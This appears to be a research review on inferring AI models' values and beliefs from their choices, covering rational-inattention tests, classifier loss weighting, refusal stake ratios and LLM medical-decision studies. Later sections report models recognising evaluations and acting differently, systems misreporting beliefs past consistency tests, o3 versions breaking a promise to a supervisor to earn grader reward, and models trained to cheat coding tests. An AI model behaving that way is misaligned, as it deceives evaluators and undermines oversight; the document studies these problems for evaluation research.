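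The evidence for costly learning is much weaker than the evidence against capacity constraints. Swapping the networks trained at 0.7 and 0.9 lowers one loss by 2.529 × 10⁻⁵ and raises the other by 2.548 × 10⁻⁵, so NIAC holds by less than 1% of either change. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, NIAC held in only 53% of the samples. They note that any other assignment of the three sets of information to the three losses would have violated NIAC, and take this as a sign that the test was powerful. But there are only six possible assignments, so an algorithm whose learning was unrelated to the loss would still have passed about one time in six.

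The test also covers costly learning in general, not specifically the posterior-separable kind. Caplin and colleagues suggest that later work add posterior separability and the Shannon cost as restrictions, which would sharpen the model's predictions and give it more chances to fail.

### What a pseudo-cost is

Caplin and colleagues call the cost in this model a "pseudo-cost". It is whatever cost would make the algorithm's learning optimal, and it need not correspond to computing time, energy or any other resource the algorithm uses. They compare it to implicit regularisation, the idea in computer science that training acts as if the loss contained an extra penalty for complexity.

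*Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022), the working-paper version of the study, suggests a possible source of such a cost. Training code often makes smaller adjustments to the network, or stops training, when the loss no longer improves. Changing the loss can therefore change how long the network trains and how finely it is adjusted.

The working paper also estimates the pseudo-costs. Each comparison between two losses limits how much more one set of information can cost than another, and adding two limits together sometimes gives a tighter one. The information learned at 0.7 must cost between 7.0 and 12.5 hundred-thousandths of a unit of loss more than the information learned at 0.99, and the information learned at 0.9 must cost between 4.5 and 9.9 more. In the same units, the gap between the costs at 0.7 and 0.9 must lie between 2.529 and 2.548. This last range is so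 narrow because its two limits almost cross, which is also why the test was only narrowly passed. If they had crossed, no pseudo-costs would have fitted.

These estimates depend on the known loss, which fixes both the relative stakes and the units.

### Training on the right costs can give worse predictions

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) reports several tasks in which the "aligned learning premise" fails. The premise is that a classifier will share a human's priorities if its training loss reflects those priorities. If a missed case of pneumonia on an X-ray is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the loss would weight it 99 times as heavily.

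They compared two procedures. In weighted training, the loss gave one class 99 times the weight of every other. In ex post weighting, they trained with equal weights, then multiplied the predicted probability of the important class by 99 and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. They judged both procedures by the weighted loss, which weighted training is supposed to minimise, and by how much weighted credit the final classifications received. One set of tests used 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single diagnosis or none, and the other used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. Each figure in the table averages five training runs.

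| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Reduction | Credit, weighted training | Credit, ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
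| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post weighting produced a lower average loss in every task. In every task except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The final classifications improved less, and in two tasks they showed no improvement to three decimal places, because a better probability often leads to the same decision. With only two classes, pneumonia or not, the effect was statistically significant but too small to matter much, as in the earlier X-ray study. Autor and colleagues infer that the problem grows as the task becomes more complex.

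They explain that weighting the loss gives the network the right incentive when it chooses a score but can weaken its incentive to learn more. Suppose the network assigns equal probability to two classes. With equal weights of 1, learning the true class would cut its expected loss from 0.69 to zero. If the weights are 1.98 and 0.02, which have the same sum but a ratio of 99, the network can reduce its expected loss to 0.056 just by giving the important class a score of 0.99. Learning the true class would then reduce the loss by only about a twelfth as much. Training adjusts the network in proportion to how much each change would reduce the loss, so distinctions that hardly affect the loss have little influence on what it learns. Multiplying both weights by a constant doesn't help, because developers would normally offset it by making smaller adjustments.

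Ex post weighting worked better in the experiments, but they do not isolate this mechanism. In the X-ray tests, its benefit was smallest for infiltration, the most common of the four diseases at 10.5% of training images, and largest for pneumonia, the rarest at 0.3%. The opposite might be expected from the two-class formula, in which a 99-to-1 weight during training weakens the incentive to learn when the probability of the important class is above about 1% and strengthens it below that. Having more than two classes may account for the difference, but Autor and colleagues do not test this.

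Weighting could also do harm for a purely statistical reason, by making the result depend on relatively few images. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation from regression theory. They reject it because it predicts that equal-weight training would do better than weighted training even without the adjustment, but it did worse. This objection isn't decisive, because unadjusted predictions don't account for the 99-to-1 ratio and so could do badly on the weighted loss even if they contained better information.

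Either way, a developer who wants a stake ratio of 3 in the refusal test may do best to train a harm detector with a ratio of 1, then have the system refuse whenever the estimated probability of harm is above 25%. The finished system would behave as if wrongful compliance were three times as bad as wrongful refusal, even though the training loss weighted the two errors equally.

### Recovering utilities and costs together

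These studies all start from a known loss. In an earlier paper, *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) tried to do without one by estimating utilities and attention costs together from the choices of 200 networks. The networks had five different designs and sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, such as ships, trucks and cats.

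Each test used 20 networks of the same design, trained for different numbers of passes through the data, from 10 to 200. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy treated the networks as 20 choosers that share an attention cost, with the true class as the state and the predicted class as the output. They then searched by computer for utilities and costs that satisfy the NIAS and NIAC inequalities. In one version, each network could have its own utility function. In the other, all 20 had the same utility function, but each could have its own unit cost of attention. Every design passed both versions, with a margin about 20 times larger when the utilities could differ.

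Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy conclude that rational inattention is a robust fit to these networks. However, the version with separate utilities could hardly have failed. If every output has a positive frequency in every state, the inversion formula for the Shannon cost gives a utility function that makes the pattern of choices optimal. One can apply the formula to each of the 20 networks separately, using the same Shannon cost for all of them. The researchers measured choice frequencies by averaging the probabilities the networks gave to each class, which are always positive, so a solution always exists. They argue that using more than one network makes the test meaningful, as fitting a line becomes meaningful with more than two points. That would be right if the networks had to share a utility function, but in this version each network has its own.

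Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy note that the margin measures how informative the predictions are, and networks that guessed at random would have a margin of zero. A large margin is therefore evidence that the networks classify well, but their accuracy already shows this, so the margin does not make the test more convincing.

The version with a shared utility function is only slightly more demanding. Each network may have its own unit cost, so a lower unit cost can always explain a more accurate network, and the half of the test that concerns attention never rules anything out. The other half, NIAS, requires each predicted class to be the best choice given how often it is right. If every correct answer is worth 1 and every mistake is worth 0, NIAS holds as long as the photographs each network labels as ships are more likely to be ships than any other single class, and likewise for the other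 nine labels. Any reasonably good set of classifiers would pass.

### Trucks and ships

Many utility functions pass the shared-utility test, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy state that all of them explain the choices equally well. They report only the one they call the sparsest, which gives each class a single number, the value of classifying it correctly. The table shows their results for trucks and ships in the VGG16 network design, under three schedules for reducing the size of training adjustments.

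| Adjustments halved every | Value for trucks | Value for ships | Trucks ÷ ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes | 170.69 | 1.43 | 119 |
| 30 passes | 11.90 | 145.99 | 0.08 |
| 40 passes | 17.09 | 20.28 | 0.84 |

They conclude from the first row that VGG16 gives correct classification of trucks about 100 times the priority of ships. The second row would imply that ships matter 12 times as much as trucks, and the third that the two matter about equally. A preference that reverses when the developer changes how quickly the adjustments shrink would be strange but possible, since different schedules produce different networks.

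The researchers' method of choosing a solution is a more likely explanation. To find the sparsest utility function, they minimised the sum of the values while keeping the sum of their squares fixed, which favours unequal values. With two classes and squares that add up to 1, equal values of 0.71 sum to 1.41, while values of 0.96 and 0.28 sum to only 1.24. The procedure therefore pushes the values as far apart as the inequalities allow. This kind of problem can also have several local solutions, so small differences in the data or in the starting point of the search could decide which class gets the high value.

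When networks are accurate, the inequalities allow a wide range of relative values. For trucks to be worth 119 times as much as ships, an image that any of the networks labels "ship" must be at least 119 times as likely to be a ship as a truck. A network that rarely confuses the two can meet this condition, and can also meet the one required for ships to be worth 119 times as much as trucks. Highly accurate refusals left the stake ratio almost unrestricted for the same reason.

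The training also suggests that the unequal values come from the selection procedure. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 photographs of each class, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy describe no weighting that would make trucks count for more than ships. Equal values are consistent with this training, and they would also pass the test if the networks' labels are usually right. The sparsest solution is not consistent with the training, and it fits the networks' choices no better than equal values would.

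A direct check would be to compute the highest and lowest truck-to-ship ratio that each set of networks allows. If the three ranges overlapped, the data would give no reason to think the schedules had produced different priorities. Another useful check would be to retrain the networks under the same schedule with different random starting points. If the reported values varied as much as they do in the table, the schedule could not be the cause.

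### Accurate predictions from the wrong values

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also used their model to predict the accuracy of networks they had not included in the fit. They added random noise to the training photographs at 11 levels, trained a network at each level, and fitted utilities and a cost to the results. For noise levels halfway between these, they averaged the utilities of the two neighbouring networks and calculated what a rationally inattentive chooser would do. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was at most 5.9 percentage points for any design and class. Averaged over classes, the gap ranged from 2.7 to 4.1 points across designs.

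These predictions do not support the values for trucks and ships, because the researchers made them with a different solution. They used the utilities with the largest margin and let them differ from network to network. The task was also fairly easy, since every new noise level lay between two already observed. A natural benchmark would be the average of the two neighbouring networks' accuracy rates, which requires no utilities or attention costs. The researchers do not report such a benchmark, so it is unclear whether the economic model improved the predictions.

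Even a model that clearly beat this benchmark could have the wrong values, just as very different stake ratios fitted the same refusal rates. Models that fit the same data with different values make different predictions only after a change that affects them differently, such as a change in the size of the stakes.

The X-ray studies come closer to a useful test of this kind, because the researchers changed the loss themselves. In their working paper, Caplin and colleagues suggested that a developer who cares 99 times as much about missed pneumonia might still do better to train with equal weights. Autor and colleagues later found this in a harder version of the task. The idea that the loss affects both what a network learns and how it chooses led to a correct prediction about new training runs. But the researchers learned nothing about the network's values, because they had set the loss.

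Where confidence scores recovered the right weight, they showed how the finished network traded one error against the other, but not how it came to do so. Suppose one developer trains a harm detector with a weight of 3 on harmful requests and sets the system to refuse when the score is above 50%. Another trains with equal weights and sets the threshold at 25%. A third trains with equal weights but includes three times as many harmful requests in the data, and sets the threshold at 50%. If all three detectors learn equally well, the systems will refuse the same requests and have the same fitted stake ratio of 3. Only the developers' records would show that the first developer's training loss was the only one that treated wrongful compliance as the worse mistake.

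## When attention costs and beliefs change from prompt to prompt

The X-ray experiments changed the loss and kept the images the same. An evaluator of a finished language model can usually change only the prompt, and a new prompt can alter the stakes, the difficulty of the request and the system's expectations at once. Each of these affects how often the system refuses, so a change in refusal rates need not reflect a change in values.

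### The same accuracy at twice the stakes

Suppose harmful and benign requests are equally common and a system treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Call the value it gains from the right output, compared with the wrong one, its stake. Under a Shannon cost, the share of right outputs is

exp(stake/κ) ÷ [1 + exp(stake/κ)].

A system with a stake of 2 and a unit attention cost of 1 gets 88% of its outputs right, and so does one with a stake of 4 and a unit cost of 2. The second system puts twice as much weight on avoiding mistakes, but its attention cost is also twice as high, so we can't tell the two apart by their accuracy.

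Within one prompt, this leaves only the scale of the stakes unknown, but it can reverse a comparison of stakes across prompts. Suppose a developer adds an instruction that raises the stake from 2 to 4, but the instruction is long and confusing, so the unit cost rises from 1 to 3. Accuracy falls from 88% to 79%. An evaluator who assumes a constant unit cost would infer that the stake fell to 1.33, when it actually doubled.

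Changing the unit cost alone does not affect the stake ratio, but changing the shape of the attention cost does. For instance, a system prompt that includes examples of disguised harm might make harm easier to establish. The system's refusal rates could then change even if its values didn't, or stay the same despite a change in its values.

### Comparing and averaging across prompts

NIAC restricts the data only if the attention cost is the same under every prompt. In the example of the confusing instruction, the system's expected utilities under the two prompts sum to 2 × 0.88 + 4 × 0.79, or 4.93. Swapping the information between the prompts would raise the total to 5.11, so the data violate NIAC even though the system learned optimally under each prompt.

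Averaging has a similar problem, because the representative-agent theorem requires the attributes to vary independently of attention costs. Earlier, a source of help seemed to be worth twice as much as a warning. But the evaluator has to mention poison in the prompt to tell the system that a refusal will include a poison-control centre's number, and mentioning poison may make a harmful request easier to recognise. If easier recognition caused half of the resulting fall in compliance, a source of help would be worth only as much as a warning.

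One response is to assume nothing about how the system processes information. Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, do this for people who share a family of priors but may each have entirely different information. They obtain a set of possible preferences instead of a single answer. In simulations, wrong assumptions about information led to estimates far from the truth. Applied to votes in the 2017 UK general election, the method did not clearly support several conclusions that followed from assuming voters were fully informed or fully uninformed.

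In the refusal test, this approach applies NIAS alone to several prompts at once. Suppose the system refuses 80% of harmful requests and 30% of benign ones under one prompt, 90% and 60% under another, and 50% and 5% under a third. The first pair of rates puts the stake ratio between 0.375 and 3.5, the second between 0.67 and 4, and the third between 0.1 and 1.9. If the system's values and prior stay the same across the prompts, only ratios from 0.67 to 1.9 fit all three. The evaluator can get this narrower range without assuming anything about attention costs, but must know that the prompts changed only the system's information.

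### Beliefs and decisions in four medical tasks

If an evaluator could observe what a system believed when it chose, the attention cost would no longer matter for recovering its values. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure language models' beliefs by describing a patient and asking for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The four tasks concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants.

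They then fitted costs for a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral, treating the model's stated probability as its belief and using a logit for the remaining randomness. For example, if a missed diagnosis costs 3, a false alarm 1 and a deferral 0.5, the best policy is to rule out the condition when its probability is below 17%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between. If a deferral costs only 0.1, the range for deferring widens to between 3% and 90%.

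The consistency score is the share of decisions that match the best decision given the probability and the costs. The table shows the scores first with the costs that should apply according to each model's output, and then with fitted costs in three conditions.

| Model | Model's own stated costs | Fitted costs, no probability in prompt | Fitted costs, model's own estimate in prompt | Fitted costs, true probability in prompt |
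|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

The fitted costs described the decisions much better than the models' own statements did. The baseline scores of 61% to 82% are less impressive than they look, though, because some models deferred almost every time in some tasks, and a model that always defers gets a perfect score once its fitted deferral cost is close to zero. The scores above 99% are also easier to reach than the baseline scores, because a model given a probability in the prompt only has to compare it with a threshold.

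Supplying a probability also changed the fitted costs. The models became more decisive, as though deferring had become more costly, even when the supplied number was the model's own estimate from the other conversation. To see how much this change in costs mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted how far the true probabilities would reduce each model's losses if its fitted costs stayed the same. Across models, tasks and target costs, the predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual reductions. When they used costs re-estimated from the decisions the models made after seeing the probabilities, the correlation was 0.75. Part of that improvement arose because the re-estimated costs came from the same decisions whose losses they were used to predict.

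Yamin and colleagues conclude that the probabilities given in the prompt changed the models' effective preferences. A change in how closely the models read each case could produce the same result. Suppose a model's costs stay fixed at 3 for missing a condition, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. It reads a case closely when asked for a probability and reports 5%, but reads it more loosely when asked for a decision, acts on a belief of 30%, and defers. An analyst who thinks it believed 5% would have to conclude that its deferral cost is at most 0.15. If the analyst then puts the 5% figure in the prompt, the model rules out the condition, and its deferral cost appears to rise to at least 0.15.

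Their robustness checks cover other kinds of error in the stated beliefs:

- Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average moved the baseline cost ratios by at most 2.5%.
- Averaging five answers to the same question, in place of a single answer, moved them by less than 2%.
- Stating the costs in the question about probability moved the answers by 0.11 to 0.22, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 between repeats of the standard question. The fitted costs changed little except for Llama's.

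The last check comes closest to addressing the problem, because it compares beliefs under two different prompts. But the model had to report a probability in response to both. None of the checks measured what a model believed while it was making a decision.

### When the system recognises a test

Besides beliefs about the patient or the request, a system may form a belief about whether it is being tested, and behave differently if it thinks it is. The state in the choice model then includes both whether the request is harmful and whether it comes from an evaluator or a real user. An evaluator who records only whether the request is harmful averages over who sent it.

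In the table's example, half the requests are harmful, and the system believes that two thirds of the harmful requests and two thirds of the benign ones are tests.

| Requests | Refusal rate, harmful | Refusal rate, benign | Shannon stake ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken for tests | 95% | 40% | 1.95 |
| Taken for real use | 50% | 10% | 0.63 |
| All requests | 80% | 30% | 1.13 |

The overall rates match those in the running example, so the evaluator would again conclude that the system gives the two mistakes about equal weight. In real use, though, this system treats wrongful refusal as the worse mistake. If it mistook only a tenth of real requests for tests, it would refuse about 55% of harmful requests instead of 80%. More test data would not reveal the problem, because all the evaluator's requests are tests and differ only in whether the system guesses that they are.

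There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites findings from 2025 that models often recognise when they are being tested, and that larger models are better at it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in all six models examined.

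How much recognition changes behaviour is less clear. According to the same review, Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. Another 2026 study found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a high recognition rate need not mean a large bias. The direction of the bias can also vary. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it realises its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

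### Changing the stakes and keeping the content

An evaluator can try to separate values from processing by keeping the request the same and changing only what each output earns. Adding a known amount to the stake would distinguish the two systems that were right 88% of the time. If a right output earns 2 extra units, the system with a stake of 2 and a unit cost of 1 rises to 98%, while the system with a stake of 4 and a unit cost of 2 rises only to 95%. Under a Shannon cost, the evaluator could then solve for each system's stake and unit cost. Doubling the stake would not distinguish the systems, because both would rise to 98%.

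This works only if the system values the extra units as the evaluator intends and the sentence announcing them changes nothing else. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide some evidence on both points. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 3 questions about probability and 13 that required a decision. Twelve of the decision questions stated the stakes, as a probability threshold for acting, as costs for the two kinds of error, or as a bet. For example, a threshold of 20% is equivalent to a missed case being four times as bad as a false alarm, and to a bet that pays 4 to 1.

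The strongest model they examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, acted close to the instructed threshold under all three descriptions. Weaker models responded to the wording as well as the stakes, and often needed a higher probability before they acted on a bet. Stated stakes therefore work better with strong models than with weak ones, but they are not fully reliable even with strong models. When Yamin and colleagues told models which costs to use, the fitted cost ratios usually moved towards the target, but for GPT-5 with high reasoning they moved away from it in 12.5% of settings.

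A different difficulty arises if the model is so obedient that it fully adopts the stated costs, because its choices then reveal nothing about the values it would have used without them. The evaluator learns about those values only if the model adds the stated stakes to its own, as in the example of the 2 extra units. The evaluator would have to establish that the model does this.

Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest that a model's information about a case stays fairly constant as the stated stakes change, which is closer to signal detection theory than to rational inattention. They summarised each model's view of a case as a single number and used it to predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, and allowing two numbers per case did not noticeably improve them. If a model had examined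 cases much more closely when the stakes were high, a single number should have predicted its answers less well. This evidence is only indirect, because their predictive model could explain sharper decisions at some stakes without any change in belief.

### Stating the answer in the prompt

Another approach is to tell the system which requests are harmful. It then has nothing to detect, so any variation comes from sampling. Suppose it refuses 95% of the requests labelled harmful and complies with 90% of those labelled benign. If we treat the variation as random utility, the stake ratio is ln(0.95/0.05) ÷ ln(0.90/0.10), or about 1.3. The evaluator could also remove the labels and attribute the additional mistakes to poor detection.

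This works only if the system believes the labels and applies the same values with and without them, and it may do neither. Labeling a request harmful could work as an instruction to refuse, and then the evaluator would be measuring obedience. The medical results show that a short factual addition to the prompt can change fitted costs a great deal, whether by changing the model's values or its processing.

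If sampling plays little part, the evaluator would also learn less from using labels than from stating probabilities for hidden requests. A system that always refuses requests labelled "harmful" and always complies with those labelled "benign" could have any positive stake ratio. Stated probabilities are less reliable for visible requests, because the system may adjust them after reading the request.

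### Giving the system more time to reason

Many models let the operator set how much they reason before answering. A larger reasoning budget should make it easier to recognise harm without changing how bad a mistake is. If a larger budget raises accuracy in the symmetric task from 88% to 95% and the stake is unchanged, the unit cost of attention has fallen by about a third. Varying the budget, together with known changes in payoffs, could identify both the stakes and the unit cost at each budget.

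Kristensen and Zhu's semiparametric method in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* relies on a variable that shifts the cost of information. This variable must not change the known part of the payoff, and tastes must be independent of it. The method also assumes that the chooser's prior does not depend on the unit cost of information. Using a reasoning budget as this variable could violate all of these assumptions, because a model that reasons for longer may recall more of its instructions or start to consider whether it is being tested.

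In Yamin and colleagues' study, GPT-5's reasoning budget seems to have affected how well the model applied a decision rule and adopted stated costs, as well as what it learned. When the prompt gave the true probability, there was little left to learn about the patient, yet consistency was 99.2% with high reasoning and 89.8% with minimal reasoning. When the researchers specified the costs, the fitted ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. An evaluator could check for these other effects by running the labelled version of the refusal test at each budget. If the refusal rates on labelled requests changed, the budget would be affecting more than detection.

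### Asking for beliefs

An evaluator who pairs stated beliefs with choices, as in the medical tasks, does not need to know the attention cost. If a system refuses whenever it reports more than a 25% chance of harm and complies whenever it reports less, its stake ratio is 3, however it arrived at those beliefs. But the evaluator must assume that the system acts on the beliefs it reports.

An earlier paper from the same group, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), sets out two tests of this assumption. First, the reported probability should contain everything the system knows about the state, so knowing its decision too should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. Second, the system's choices should shift towards a diagnosis as the reported probability of that diagnosis rises. The paper proves that, for a broad class of nearly rational choosers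 with unknown utilities, such data can test only these two conditions. The proof assumes that utility depends only on the output and the state, not on the prompt.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the main statistical test of the first condition, so the decisions contained some information that the reported probabilities left out. The amount was small for the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek. Adding the decision to the reported probabilities reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 5% to 6% for these two models and 15% for Llama. Choices moved in the right direction with reported beliefs in most combinations, and clearly violated the second condition in only one.

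Other evidence is also fairly favourable to reported beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' decisions about whether to take on tasks were approximately rational given their own estimates of success. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's data, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

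But these tests cannot detect every false report. Suppose a system has a stake ratio of 3 and always reports half its true probability of harm. Its reports still contain all its information and rise with its beliefs, so it passes both tests. The evaluator sees it start refusing when it reports a 12.5% probability of harm, and infers a stake ratio of 7 instead of 3. By comparing the reports with how often requests are actually harmful, the evaluator could learn that the reports are too low, but not whether the system misreports its beliefs or sincerely underestimates harm. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting.

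The evaluator also has to choose whether to ask for the belief and the decision in the same conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which reasoning preceded the answer, and beliefs usually predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. This favours asking for both in the same run. Yamin and colleagues used separate conversations so that stating a belief could not influence the decision, and they found that models decided differently when their own estimate was in the prompt. One possible compromise is to copy a run's reasoning into two conversations, then ask for a probability in one and a decision in the other.

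### Reading beliefs from internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a model's internal activity. An evaluator could use one to estimate what a system believes about a request while it is deciding, without asking it. This would address the main gap in the medical tasks, where the stated belief came from a different conversation. It would also help with test recognition, because the evaluator could separate the requests the system took for tests from the rest and calculate a stake ratio for each group.

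This approach assumes that the probe measures a belief the system uses. Yamin and colleagues point out that researchers usually train probes on examples with correct labels, which brings in outside information. A probe might learn to detect harm from features of the request that the system represents but never treats as signs of harm. Its output would then be more accurate than the system's own belief, and the evaluator would blame the system's values for mistakes caused by its poor recognition of harm.

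*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that an internal representation should be coherent before we call it a belief. For example, it should give the same answer when a sentence is rephrased. The paper also argues that coherence alone is too weak a standard, and found that an earlier method that relied on it was fragile. A stronger check is to change the representation and see whether the choices change, as Gilg and colleagues did with a direction that predicted preferences. Even then, the evaluator needs numerical probabilities to infer the stakes. Break-even beliefs of 0.25 and 0.5 imply stake ratios of 3 and 1, and a probe that only ranks requests from least to most suspicious cannot distinguish them.

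### Training beliefs into the system

Researchers can change a model's beliefs instead of measuring them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this to test whether models pursue what their developers want or what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores outputs in training. The two motives lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary choice data cannot distinguish them.

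The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what the grader and another party wanted. They used documents instead of the prompt because a model might not believe claims in a prompt, or might recognise them as a test. The documents never described how AI models behave, because a model could have copied the description.

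An early version of the method, which described only one party's wishes, gave misleading results. Models that learned what one party wanted tended to assume that the others wanted the same. The final version therefore sets two parties against each other and uses two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader wants a certain behaviour and the other party wants the opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

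rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it − rate when the other party wants it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then keep the promise or break it to finish the job. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. With harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, gaps in favour of the grader also tended to grow during training, while gaps between other parties changed much less.

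They checked the method on models with known motives. They trained three copies of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right party for each on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it estimated that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that model. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points after that training for one model, and from 2 to 15 points for the other.

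The method reveals motives only if training on the documents changes the intended beliefs and nothing else that affects the gap. The early version of o3 broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets made honesty more prominent. Comparing two copies removes only the effects that are the same in both. The documents also did not specify how much reward was at stake, so a gap of 78 points does not show how much honesty the model would give up for a given amount of reward.

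An evaluator could use the same technique to change a system's prior, teaching one copy that half of all requests are harmful and another that only 30% are. As before, a model with a Shannon cost predicts that the second copy will refuse less often, while a random-utility model predicts no difference. But equal refusal rates would not be enough to show that random utility was right, because the copies might not have recalled what they were taught. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often repeat what they had learned when asked directly, yet did not reliably recall it during a task.
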